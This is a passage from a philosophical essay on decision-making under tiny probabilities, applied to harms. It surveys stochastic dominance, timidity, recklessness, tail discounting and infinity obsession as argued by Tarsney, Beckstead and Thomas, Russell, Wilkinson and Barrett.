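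The examples below show how different the two situations are. Tarsney assumes a modest background uncertainty, with a 95% chance that the background lies within 500 lives of its average. Each gamble has a 0.5 chance of losing one life, and the alternative is to do nothing.

| Possible gain | Chance of it needed for higher expected value | Chance of it needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 0.25 | about 0.25226 |
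| 2,000 lives | 0.00025 | about 0.0030047 |

The two standards require almost the same chance for the small gain, but dominance requires a chance about 12 times as high for the large one. When Tarsney uses a background distribution with the same 95% range but much more probability at its extremes, the chances required for dominance rise to about 0.26 for the small gain and 0.0095 for the large one.

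Real background uncertainty is far greater. Tarsney measures it by the width of the narrowest range that contains half the probability. If the choice is between saving one life for sure and a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number, the long shot can be dominant only if its probability is at least roughly one divided by that width. Tarsney considers a billion lives a conservative figure for the width, which gives a threshold of at most about one in a billion. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² lives has an expected value of 10²² lives, but a person may be free to save the one life instead.

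Unlike Buffon's or Monton's thresholds, this one depends on what else is at stake and does not require anyone to treat small probabilities as zero. A person may always choose the option with the higher expected value, and below the threshold they may also choose the one with the lower expected value.

### Whether act A remains permissible

The same method applies to the opening case. For any given amount of suffering, the harm that B leaves affects whether the total reaches that amount only if the background is within 1,000 years of it. The harm that A leaves can do so over a range of 10¹⁵ years, but with a probability of only one in a billion. As the background becomes more uncertain, the 1,000-year range contains less probability. If the background distribution has the shape used in Tarsney's main example, B dominates A once the narrowest range containing half the probability is about 1.2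 trillion years of severe suffering wide.

If a century of severe suffering is as bad as one life is good, a width of a billion lives equals 100 billion years, and A is permissible. But a width of 12 billion lives would be enough to make B obligatory. Tarsney argues that the true width is much larger than a billion lives, since the observable universe alone has between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies, and nobody knows how many beings live in them or how well their lives go. So on Tarsney's view, a person who cares about the total probably has to choose B. A would be permissible if the chance of the vast harm were far lower.

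This also undermines the other two ways of defending A. Any utility function that always assigns higher utility to a better total, bounded or not, favours a stochastically dominant option. The bounded function favoured A because it measured 1,000 years of suffering from a baseline of no suffering. Someone who applies either a bounded utility function or Buchak's theory to the total value of the universe has to agree with expected value theory whenever the background is uncertain enough for B to dominate.

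Tarsney's result depends on the background being independent of what the act achieves. That is doubtful when the same unknown fact affects both. For example, someone unsure whether insects can suffer is unsure both how much suffering the universe contains and how much good it does to help insects. The universe may also be infinite, and Tarsney admits that it is unclear how to extend the argument to that case. Someone who cares only about the difference they make, rather than the total, can also refuse to count the background.

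Tarsney's later work is more cautious about replacing expected utility theory. *Exceeding Expectations* defends stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice, or at least as a position worth exploring. Tarsney's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a later article on the same argument, *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming in *Noûs*. That article still distinguishes ordinary choices from those that depend on tiny probabilities, but presents this as only a small departure from orthodox decision theory. A person could accept this view and still hold that everyone must maximise the expectation of some utility function that increases with moral value.

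In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney suggests that people who dislike following tiny probabilities should allow incomplete preferences, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. Such a person can favour sure improvements over small shifts in probability until earlier choices commit them to stop. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears argue against many kinds of gaps in the moral ranking of outcomes and gambles. The two positions are compatible if a person's preferences are permitted to be less complete than the facts about what is better. But if people ought to prefer whichever prospect is morally better, the newer argument leaves less room for incomplete preferences.

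## Objections to refusing the trade

A negatively timid person will at some point refuse the devil's offer to shorten the suffering. Beckstead and Thomas raise several objections to this refusal that do not depend on a threshold. They state these objections for benefits, such as lives saved, but say that each has a counterpart for harms, which is the relevant version here.

### Sparing one possible victim

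A timid person might say that even a slight rise in the probability of an enormous harm is serious. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a chain of trades in which the change on that side of each trade is tiny. The version for harms begins with a 0.1 chance that 1,000 people will suffer severely, split into two parts with probabilities 0.099 and 0.001. Each step multiplies the number of victims in the likelier part by ten and removes one victim from the other part.

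| Step | Victims with probability 0.099 | Victims with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0 |

Each step seems to make things worse, because it brings a 0.099 chance of ten times as many victims and only a 0.001 chance of sparing one person. If every step does make things worse, then by transitivity a 0.099 chance of 10¹⁰⁰³ victims is worse than a 0.1 chance of 1,000. Someone who denies this must think that, at some step, the chance of sparing one person makes up for the chance of a tenfold increase. If they would deny it however many victims there were at the end, there must be a step at which they think no increase, however large, would outweigh the chance of sparing one person.

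A person who believes that badness has a limit can explain where the chain breaks. If the function used earlier is applied to victims instead of years, the twentieth step is the first to count as an improvement. That step raises the number of victims in the likelier part from 10²² to 10²³ and lowers the number in the other part from 981 to 980. It counts as an improvement because, on this view, 10²² victims are already almost as bad as anything could be. This explanation is consistent, but hardly anyone would find it a good reason to add 9 × 10²² victims.

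People who discount small probabilities have a better reply. They can agree that all 1,000 steps make things worse, because 0.099 and 0.001 are both well above any plausible threshold for discounting. They have to reject a step only in a chain that starts just above their threshold and has a likelier part just below it, where threshold timidity already causes problems.

### One second, and a doubtful history

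The earlier coin toss showed that a limit on badness can lead a person to accept far more suffering on heads to avoid two years of it on tails. In Beckstead and Thomas's case, the difference on tails is one second. The table adapts their case to suffering and uses the same function.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 10²⁸ years | 1 hour and 1 second |
| Second prospect | 10⁸⁰ years | 1 hour |

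The second prospect counts as better because the extra suffering on heads lowers its value by about 10⁻¹⁸, and the one second saved on tails is worth about three times as much.

In Buchak's theory, a person could try to avoid this result by giving more weight to the worse side of the coin. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this correction is too strong for ordinary cases. If the first prospect had 10⁴⁰ years on heads, the worse side would need more than three trillion times the weight of the better side. Someone with that attitude to risk would rather suffer for a day than toss a coin that leads either to no suffering or to suffering for a day and one second.

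Tail discounting needs no correction here, because it matches expected value theory when the probabilities are one half. So this objection is a reason to prefer discounting to a limit on badness, but a much weaker reason to give up timidity.

A limit on value can also favour long shots, so it may not suit someone who favours act A because it seems absurd to stake so much on a tiny probability. In Beckstead and Thomas's case "Lingering doubt", life in Utopia is extremely good, and reliable records describe a past that was just as good. Historians cannot rule out a few conspiracy theories, such as that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would give a similar benefit to a few people, and only if a conspiracy theory is true. The second policy may be better if value has a limit. If the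 past was good, the world is already near the limit, so helping everyone adds almost nothing to its value.

For harms, suppose the records show 10²⁰ years of severe suffering, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they are false and no one suffered severely. On the same function, an act that spares ten billion people a year of suffering each if the records are true is worth about 10⁻²⁰. An act that spares one person a year of suffering if the records are false is worth about 10⁻¹⁹, ten times as much.

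Barrett gives a starker example about happy lives. In it, you almost certainly live in a world of 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that you are alone. If 10¹⁰ lives are close enough to the limit, it is better to add one life in case you are alone than to add 10⁶⁰ lives in case you are not. Barrett calls this verdict "worse than fanatical", since both the probability and the possible gain are tiny.

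One reply is to apply the limit only to what the choice affects. The past then no longer counts, and helping ten billion people is better. Tail discounting also avoids these cases, but it favors some gambles with probabilities just above the threshold.

### Suffering in another galaxy

The past matters in "Lingering doubt" because of the limit on value, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that every timid view makes some choices depend on things nobody can affect. They compare three prospects. (Their letters are unrelated to acts A and B.) For harms, *n* and *N* are numbers of victims, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities of two events that cannot both happen.

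| Prospect | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| B | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| C | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

Negative timidity implies that in some such case C is no worse than B, even though *N* is a trillion times *n* and *q* is less than a trillionth of *p*. On this view, the slight fall in probability from *p* + *q* to *p* matters more than any increase in the number of victims.

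Suppose that the *n* victims in the first column live in another galaxy, where nobody here can affect them. Prospect A is then what happens if nobody here suffers. B adds *n* victims here with the tiny probability *q*, and C adds *N* victims here with the much greater probability *p*. C adds a trillion times as many victims as B, with more than a trillion times the probability, but a timid person does not think C is worse than B.

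One act would prevent a 0.5 chance of 10¹⁷ years of suffering here, and another would prevent a 0.0005 chance of 10¹⁴ years here. The two harms cannot both happen. By the function used earlier, the first act is about a thousand times better if there is no suffering elsewhere. But if the event behind the larger harm would also cause 10¹⁴ years of suffering in a distant galaxy, the second act is better, even though nobody's choice affects the distant suffering.

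Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) raises a similar objection about ancient Egypt. Philosophers had long objected to the theory that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, because it implies that whether it is good to create a person can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

The general principle behind these objections is separability: adding the same unaffected prospect to two others never changes which of them is better. Russell replies that separability cannot be true in general if the total is all that matters and has no limit. In Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, the author concedes this and gives a simple proof, which also works for harms. Toss a coin, and then play the St Petersburg game with years of suffering as the prizes. In prospect H, people suffer the result only if the coin landed heads. In prospect T, they suffer it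 only if the coin landed tails. H and T give the same probability of every amount of suffering, so they are equally bad. But suppose a distant galaxy already faces H, with the same coin and the same game. The total suffering is then:

| Prospect here | Probability ½ | Probability ¼ | Probability ⅛ | Probability 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | … |
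| T | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | … |

T is now worse by stochastic dominance, so reckless people who accept stochastic dominance and care about the total must let distant events affect some of their choices too.

Beckstead and Thomas anticipated part of this reply. They allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable and object only to the dramatic ones that timidity requires. Russell answers that if separability fails, people should lose much of their confidence in particular judgements that seem to rest on it. One could restrict the principle to prospects with finitely many outcomes. This would exclude H and T but still support the argument from the other galaxy. But if distant events are irrelevant because nobody can affect them, it is hard to see why the number of possible outcomes should matter.

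Russell also holds that separability conflicts with recklessness itself. He proves a slightly different result, that separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance combined with compensation, the assumption that a large enough change in one galaxy can always offset a change in another. He then states, without giving the proof, that separability, stochastic dominance and some further assumptions imply that recklessness is false.

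Russell describes a view that keeps separability by giving up compensation. It sets one limit on the value of what happens nearby and another on the value of what happens far away, then adds the two values. Distant suffering then has no effect on choices here, so the objection from the other galaxy fails. But on this view, once a galaxy contains enough suffering, more victims there make almost no difference, although the same victims would matter greatly somewhere else.

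### Learning about the ancient Indus Valley

Wilkinson considers another argument for recklessness more compelling still. It also begins with a remote place, but it concerns what a person would think after learning more about it. Applied to the opening case, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose someone thinks that act B is no better than act A, however large the vast harm is. Learning exactly how much people suffered in the ancient Indus Valley should not change this, because neither act affects it. Russell calls this principle background independence.
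2. At present the person does not know how much people suffered there. If the uncertainty is great enough and the vast harm is large enough, B stochastically dominates A, as in Tarsney's earlier result. B is therefore better.
3. The person could spend years on excavations and find out the true amount. Whatever it was, they would conclude that B is no better than A.

In a passage Russell quotes, Wilkinson asks, "So why do the many years of research?" The person already knows what they would conclude, so it seems irrational not to conclude it now. This argument relies on negative reflection, the principle that if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to a question turns out to be, it is not better before the answer is known.

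Uncertainty about how much suffering there was in an ancient valley is too small for the opening case, where the range containing half the probability would have to be more than a trillion years of suffering wide. Uncertainty about distant galaxies might be large enough, and the same argument applies to them.

Russell answers that the premises cannot all be true, because stochastic dominance and negative reflection together imply that recklessness is false. This time the paper includes the proof. A version for harms uses two independent St Petersburg games. If the coin first lands heads on toss *n*, the first game causes 2ⁿ years of suffering. The second uses a separate coin and causes 2ⁿ + 1 years. Stochastic dominance ranks the first game as better. But suppose someone plays the second game and learns that it caused some finite number of years of suffering. If every year is equally bad,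 expected value theory now ranks the first game as worse, because its expected suffering is infinite. This is true whatever the result was, so the first game is better before the result is known but not better given any particular result. Russell shows that every reckless view allows games like these, whether or not it uses expected values.

So Russell holds that the general principles behind both arguments count against recklessness. But timidity is still open to objection, because weaker principles can still support recklessness. One of these is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options are equally good when some event does not happen, a person must rank them by how good they are when the event does happen. Russell proves that this principle, together with stochastic dominance, background independence, compensation and a modest assumption about which prospects are comparable,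 implies recklessness about benefits, about harms, or about both.

Russell illustrates the result with a utility function in which *n* happy lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, which approaches but never exceeds zero as *n* grows. Background independence requires the function to keep the same shape when *n* is negative, which represents unhappy lives, so it has no lower limit. Ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024, one has −2, and none has −1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten unhappy lives is therefore slightly worse than one unhappy life for certain. The same function flipped vertically and horizontally describes someone who is timid about harms but reckless about benefits. Anyone who accepts Russell's assumptions therefore cannot both choose act A however large the vast harm is and refuse Bostrom's mugger however much he promises.

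People who discount small probabilities already reject the sure-thing principle, so they can refuse the mugger and choose A. Others can do so by leaving many prospects unranked. Tarsney uses "permissivism" for the view that rationality requires neither reckless preferences nor their opposites. Russell finds Tarsney's earlier theory "half-hearted" as a rejection of recklessness, because it implies that extreme long shots are not better than safe options but does not imply that they are worse. That theory would still permit choosing A when neither act stochastically dominates the other, which may be all that many people who prefer A want.

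Russell does not claim to know which view is true and finds every consistent option strange.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett, in a paper from December 2024, is more confident that people should reject recklessness, a position Barrett calls moderation. The argument has five premises:

1. Recklessness is so implausible that only a very strong argument could justify accepting it.
2. Discounting small probabilities avoids recklessness in a more plausible way than limiting value does.
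3. The devil's chain does not refute discounting, because the threshold can be vague.
4. Separability gives no reason to prefer recklessness to discounting.
5. Consistency over time gives no such reason either.

To support the first premise, Barrett imagines a choice between a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has the higher expected value, but most people would fund the charity. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about probability are unreliable. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett accepts that such biases exist but thinks the case against recklessness becomes stronger on reflection. The studies seem to weaken his appeal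 to intuition more when the subject is harm, since they show people ignoring dangers far more likely than one in a billion.

The second premise rests partly on the example of the person who may be alone in the world. Barrett also changes the research to have a 0.9 chance of success, which makes it seem clearly better than the charity. But if value has a limit, the charity could still be better if saving 1,000 lives would bring the world close enough to that limit. This example is weaker than the first because a defender of the limit can set it much higher. Barrett is more persuasive in agreeing with Beckstead and Thomas that further suffering does not become less bad.

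Barrett shares Kosonen's worry that tail discounting can ignore a harm or count it, depending on what else might happen. If the opening case included a separate 0.01 chance of 10¹⁵ years of suffering that nobody could prevent, tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million would favour B. Barrett therefore prefers difference-making discounting, under which we first work out how each act would change what happens anyway, then discount the least likely changes. This view still favours A.

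The third premise is the reply to the devil's chain described earlier. For the fourth, Barrett uses Russell's result that nobody can keep both separability and stochastic dominance if value has no limit. Reckless people might fall back on a version of separability for finitely many outcomes, which discounters still violate. Barrett replies that this version has no independent motivation and little practical use, because nobody can be certain that distant regions have only finitely many possible histories. Barrett also considers Wilkinson's version, which covers only distant events that are probabilistically independent of the options. The objection is that an unknown law of physics or fact about human nature could affect both the distant events and the options.

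This objection is fair, but it also applies to Beckstead and Thomas's table, where the distant suffering and the larger local harm occur in exactly the same circumstances. Someone who finds such coincidences too contrived to worry about can disregard the table. The Indus Valley argument doesn't depend on a coincidence, because its background is independent of both acts.

Barrett then offers a principle that discounters can satisfy, baseline separability, which requires a person to rank two changes the same way whatever would have happened without them. Difference-making discounting satisfies it but sometimes violates stochastic dominance. The next table adapts Barrett's example to harms. A person must choose between one certain victim here and a 0.2 chance of 1,000 victims here, while between zero and four people will suffer elsewhere. Each column has a probability of 0.2.

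| Victims | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with one certain victim here | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the risk of 1,000 here | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Someone who ignored a 0.2 chance would take the risk. Whether they take it or not, the total number of victims has an equal chance of being 1, 2, 3 or 4, but the remaining possibility is 1,000 victims if they take the risk and 5 if they refuse it. Nobody ignores chances as high as 0.2, but Barrett notes that the same example can be built for any probability with enough columns. Barrett finds it hard to choose between the two principles but leans towards giving up stochastic dominance. Many people will find that unacceptable, since a person who cares about the victims should want the better set of totals.

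The fifth premise concerns negative reflection and similar principles. Discounters violate these principles, which exposes them to money pumps. Reckless people also violate them, as the two St Petersburg games show, and Barrett argues that reckless people's losses can be worse because an exploiter could extract any finite amount from them. Difference-making discounters are also vulnerable to a cycle of trades that tail discounters avoid.

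If all five premises are true, the arguments for recklessness are at best inconclusive, and the decision has to rest on the first premise. That premise may be enough for someone who is much more certain that the charity is better than the research. It is harder to rely on for harms, since Beckstead and Thomas think their objections count especially heavily against negative timidity.

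## Objections to following tiny probabilities

Barrett's defence of moderation ultimately rests on how implausible it is to let a tiny chance of a vast payoff outweigh anything certain. In Tarsney's example, someone can either have 100 happy years for certain or take a gamble that gives a one-in-a-googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of an even better life and instant death otherwise. Tarsney expects most people to choose the 100 years, no matter how good the better life would be, and to judge the same way when the future of all sentient life on Earth is at stake. In the version for harms, a reckless person accepts a very bad outcome for certain to avoid a one-in-a-googol chance of something far worse.

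### How much the intuition shows

Beckstead and Thomas suggest two ways to explain this intuition away. First, nobody can picture payoffs that large. Second, anyone who faced such a choice in real life would have good reason to doubt the evidence, or to wonder whether they were hallucinating or being tricked. People may carry these doubts over to an imagined case even though its description rules them out.

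Some experiments support the explanation. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, cite one in which people asked about saving 2,000 birds would pay as much as people asked about saving 20,000. Wilkinson cites a study of fingerprint evidence in which jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. People can therefore be insensitive both to the size of a benefit and to probabilities, the two quantities that expected value theory multiplies.

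However, if intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable, they are also poor evidence against timidity. The devil's ten-thousandth trade looks like an improvement only to someone who trusts their judgement that 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years are far better than 10⁹⁹⁹⁹.

Monton defends the intuition by arguing that nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-billion chances to average out. Wilkinson grants that this may matter to people choosing for themselves, but replies that many people make moral choices, and some of their long shots will succeed. For example, if a billion people each took an independent one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a disaster, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. This reply is less convincing for a single vast harm like the one in act B, because if that harm was never going to happen, all billion attempts to prevent it were unnecessary.

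Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that people may ignore outcomes with a probability slightly above zero. He reasons that they may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and that any rule for real people must allow a margin of error because nobody can assign exact probabilities. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need its own margin of error. If people may ignore probabilities below some small number ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every probability.

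### A gamble worse than all its outcomes

A stronger case against recklessness uses general principles instead of intuitions about particular gambles. Beckstead and Thomas use two, the first of which they also apply to Duff's tie:

- *Outcome-outcome dominance*: if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, A is at least as good as B.
- *Prospect-outcome dominance*: if A is better than every possible outcome of B, A is better than B.

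The second principle means, for example, that someone who prefers their lottery ticket to every prize in another lottery should not swap it for a ticket in that lottery.

The St Petersburg game has long caused trouble for people who maximise expected utility and set no limit on it. They value the game above any finite prize, but every prize it can pay is finite. By prospect-outcome dominance, the game would have to be better than itself. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility, because recklessness is enough to construct a similar gamble. For suffering, the construction goes as follows:

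1. Start with any finite harm *x*₀, such as one year of severe suffering.
2. By negative recklessness, some finite harm *x*₁ is so large that a ½ chance of it is worse than *x*₀ for certain.
3. For the same reason, a ¼ chance of some harm *x*₂ is worse than *x*₁ for certain, a ⅛ chance of some harm *x*₃ is worse than *x*₂ for certain, and so on.
4. Let G be a gamble with a ½ chance of *x*₁, a ¼ chance of *x*₂, a ⅛ chance of *x*₃, and so on.
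5. Compare G with a simpler prospect that causes *x*₃ in the same circumstances as G and no suffering otherwise. G never turns out better than this prospect, so by outcome-outcome dominance it is at least as bad.
6. The simpler prospect is worse than *x*₂ for certain. By transitivity, G is also worse than *x*₂ for certain.

The last two steps apply to every harm in the list, so G is worse than each of its possible outcomes. If prospect-outcome dominance holds for harms, G must be worse than itself, which is impossible.

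For someone who maximises expected value and thinks every year of suffering equally bad, G could begin like this:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of suffering | 3 | 13 | 105 | 1,681 | … |

Half of the time, G causes only three years of suffering. Yet this person would rather accept 1,681 years for certain, or any later number in the table, than face G. Whatever G turns out to cause, they will be relieved, because they considered G worse than any of its possible results.

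A timid theory can block the construction. If badness has a limit, the construction eventually reaches a step where no harm is large enough to continue it. Tail discounting has the same effect once the probabilities fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore count G and its counterpart for benefits as a serious objection to recklessness.

Anyone who wants to keep both recklessness and transitivity has to give up one of the dominance principles. Beckstead and Thomas find outcome-outcome dominance the more compelling of the two. Russell defends a version of it on the grounds that people compare prospects to get better outcomes, so a ranking that puts an option below one that is sure to turn out worse is useless as a guide. This defence covers only options that turn out strictly better in every case, and G ties with the simpler prospect when *x*₃ occurs. However, making each harm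 in G slightly larger and choosing the later ones to match avoids the tie. A reckless person would therefore do better to give up prospect-outcome dominance.

### Swapping one gamble for another

Russell and Isaacs show that giving it up can lead someone to waste money predictably. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same prizes, and to add $100. Lin likes the offer and spends $50 on a ride to the stranger's house. On the doorstep, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own game has not been played yet, and she values her ticket above any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have foreseen that she would spend the $50 for nothing.

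Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any question with a finite or infinite list of possible answers, each with a positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given every answer, and better given at least one, the principle implies that it is better overall. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result of the stranger's game, but prefers the stranger's ticket given any result of her own game. The principle would therefore make each ticket better than the other.

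The same happens with two independent copies of G, as with the two games of suffering in Russell's reply to Wilkinson. Someone with such preferences may also reject good advice. A friend who shared Lin's values and had already seen the result of the stranger's game would have told her to stay at home, whatever the result. Lin knows this before she sets out and still prefers to make the trade.

Some philosophers accept such consequences. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that in infinite cases rationality does not always require people to avoid a strategy that is sure to do worse than another. Sometimes each of infinitely many strategies is worse than some other, so nobody can be blamed for failing to pick the best. Russell and Isaacs reply that Lin has only a few strategies to choose from, and none of them is sure to do better than staying at home. Arntzenius, Elga and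 Hawthorne also argue that a person cannot control their future self, so a series of rational choices may end in a loss. Russell and Isaacs point out that this would equally undermine a standard argument for the ordinary sure-thing principle, which concerns questions with finitely many answers. That principle is central to expected utility theory, so someone who is reckless because they accept the theory would find this result hard to accept.

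Wilkinson, who defends recklessness, concedes that it conflicts with the infinite principle if stochastic dominance is true. He keeps stochastic dominance and looks for a weaker sure-thing principle, which would apply when every answer leaves a person with the same two options and merely adds some amount to both. It would not apply to Lin, because learning the result of one game turns one of her options into a fixed sum. His approach may make recklessness consistent, but Lin still wastes her $50.

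Another defence, in *Why I'm a fanatic*, is that the problem comes from the strange mathematics of infinity, which causes trouble for many views besides recklessness. This defence has some merit. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that if there may be infinitely many people, a dominance principle much like outcome-outcome dominance conflicts with the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall. The conflict affects many theories besides utilitarianism and expected value theory. But views that limit badness or discount tails avoid the particular problem G raises, because G can't be constructed under them.

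Russell and Isaacs do not treat their own argument as decisive. They cite the philosopher Vann McGee, who objects that if utility has a limit, a person should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided those years would start far enough in the future. They also see nothing wrong with someone who would pay a dollar for a chance at a longer life, however small the chance, provided the life would be long enough. They find such examples most compelling when the question is how many people to save from harm, and they say they are "not sure what to think".

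### Any chance of infinite suffering

A reckless person who gives up prospect-outcome dominance still faces an objection about infinity obsession. Beckstead and Thomas define this as the view that any positive probability of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any finite payoff for certain. For harms, it is the view that any positive probability of infinite suffering is worse than any finite amount of suffering for certain. The suffering could be infinite because one being suffers for ever or because infinitely many beings suffer for a limited time.

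Negative recklessness leads to this view in a few steps:

1. Take any finite harm *x* and any positive probability *p*.
2. By negative recklessness, a *p* chance of some finite harm *y* is worse than *x* for certain.
3. Infinite suffering is worse than *y*. If it would occur in exactly the same circumstances as *y*, a *p* chance of it never turns out better than a *p* chance of *y*. By outcome-outcome dominance, it is at least as bad.
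4. By transitivity, a *p* chance of infinite suffering is worse than *x* for certain.

Each premise is hard to reject. Outcome-outcome dominance requires here only that replacing a harm with a greater one does not improve a prospect, though someone might deny the principle in more complicated cases.

A reckless person might accept 1,000 years of suffering to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵ years, but not to remove a much smaller chance of the same harm. An infinity-obsessed person, however, would disregard infinite suffering only if they were completely certain it was impossible.

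Wilkinson accepts this consequence for benefits. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making it possible to run infinitely many blissful lives that would not otherwise exist. Wilkinson's view implies that funding the research is better even if that chance is one in a googol.

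A stronger form of infinity obsession follows from what Beckstead and Thomas call eventwise dominance. Suppose that A is at least as good as B if some claim is true, and better than B if it is false. Then A is better than B. This is a version of the sure-thing principle, but Beckstead and Thomas use it only in ways that are compatible with Buchak's theory as well. Consider two prospects:

| | Probability of infinite suffering | Suffering otherwise |
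|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 0.000002 | None |
| Second prospect | 0.000001 | 10⁸⁰ years |

Suppose that whenever the second prospect leads to infinite suffering, the first does too, so they are equally bad in those cases. In all other cases, the second leads to 10⁸⁰ years of suffering, while the first has about a one-in-a-million chance of infinite suffering and otherwise causes none. An infinity-obsessed person considers the first worse in these cases, so by eventwise dominance it is worse overall. They must accept 10⁸⁰ years of suffering, almost for certain, to lower the probability of infinite suffering by one in a million. They would have to accept it even if the reduction were much smaller.

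If infinite stakes make all acts equal, as Duff argues, people could break the tie by adopting a rule that ranks acts by their chance of an infinite payoff. Here, the same ranking follows from recklessness and some modest principles, without anyone assigning an infinite expected value to an act.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless people are also likely to be obsessed with generalised St Petersburg gambles. Every outcome of these gambles is finite, so the problem remains even for someone certain that infinite suffering is impossible. Suppose G is such a gamble, and its possible harms grow without limit. G is then worse than any finite harm *y*, so by eventwise dominance, a *p* chance of facing G is worse than a *p* chance of *y*. For a reckless person, if *y* is large enough, a *p* chance of *y* is worse than suffering any given finite harm for certain. Any chance of facing G is therefore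 worse than any finite harm.

Timidity about finite harms also doesn't guarantee that a person will avoid infinity obsession. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who thinks going to the aquarium is infinitely better than going to the park. She prefers any increase in her chance of the aquarium, however slight, to any increase in her chance of the park. Her preferences satisfy the Countable Sure Thing Principle, and Russell and Isaacs see no reason to call them irrational. Someone could likewise believe that there is a limit to how bad finite suffering can be, and that infinite suffering is infinitely worse than any finite amount. To avoid infinity obsession, a timid person must apply the limit, or the discounting, to infinite harms as well.

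### Research that never ends

Beckstead and Thomas give an example of what infinity obsession could lead to. In "Infinite research vs. utopia", humanity's descendants have reached the limits of technology. They are very confident, though not certain, that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff, and they are right. They can use their vast resources either to create an extremely good but finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve an infinite payoff.

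If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure will make them more confident that the research is hopeless, but they will continue unless they become completely certain, which may never happen.

If the prize were finite, they could be reckless and still eventually stop their research. Suppose the prize were a million times as good as the utopia, and their probability of success started at one in 1,000 and became ten times smaller with every century of failure. After four centuries it would be one in ten million, so research would have only a tenth of the utopia's expected value, and a person who maximises expected value would build the utopia. With an infinite prize, research has the higher expected value as long as the probability of success is above zero, so that person would never stop.

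The counterpart for suffering is at least as troubling. Suppose a civilisation could either relieve all remaining severe suffering or use the same resources to investigate whether infinite suffering might arise somewhere and how to prevent it. If its members are infinity-obsessed, they will leave real victims without help while they look for a danger that does not exist.

### Whether finite and infinite stakes favour the same acts

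Beckstead and Thomas think such choices could matter now, because current cosmology does not rule out infinite payoffs, and it is hard to claim that what people do has exactly no effect on the probability of such payoffs. If so, infinity-obsessed people should perhaps devote all their resources to changing that probability. Or they may have no idea what to do, because they cannot tell which acts would raise or lower it.

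Beckstead and Thomas consider a reply that relies on what Bostrom calls an empirical stabilizing assumption, a factual assumption under which the acts that are best for finite payoffs are also broadly the best overall. For example, helping humanity's descendants survive and flourish may be best in both respects. The future could contain an enormous number of good lives, and a flourishing civilisation would be relatively well placed to achieve an infinite payoff if one is possible. Beckstead and Thomas think there might be significant overlap of this kind, but they do not regard the matter as settled.

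Even if the reply is right about which acts are best, it gives strange reasons for them. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, an infinity-obsessed person's main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for somebody to discover how to provide infinite value. The terrible experience of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

They make the argument only for flourishing, and it is less plausible for suffering. A civilisation that can create infinitely many happy lives may also be able to create infinitely many miserable ones. If the positronium computers in Dyson's Wager worked, they could presumably run minds in agony as well as in bliss. A powerful civilisation might prevent infinite suffering, or it might cause it.

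The effect of a civilisation's survival on finite suffering is also uncertain, and there is no obvious reason why it should go in the same direction as the effect on infinite suffering. Suppose that an advanced civilisation would probably prevent a vast amount of finite suffering, but would also slightly raise the chance of infinite suffering, because only advanced technology could produce it. Someone concerned with finite suffering would then want the civilisation to survive, while an infinity-obsessed person who cares only about suffering would not.

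The reply is more plausible for some narrower aims, such as getting future decision-makers to care more about suffering and to be less inclined to threaten or fight one another. These changes seem to make both finite and infinite suffering less likely, so a person could pursue them without knowing which kind matters more.

But this does not help much in the case of aid to people who are suffering now. A hospital that relieves severe pain has no clear effect on the probability of infinite suffering. An infinity-obsessed person would still have to judge the hospital mainly by that effect, however small, and would consider its patients' relief only to break a tie.

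## Acting while unsure which view is right

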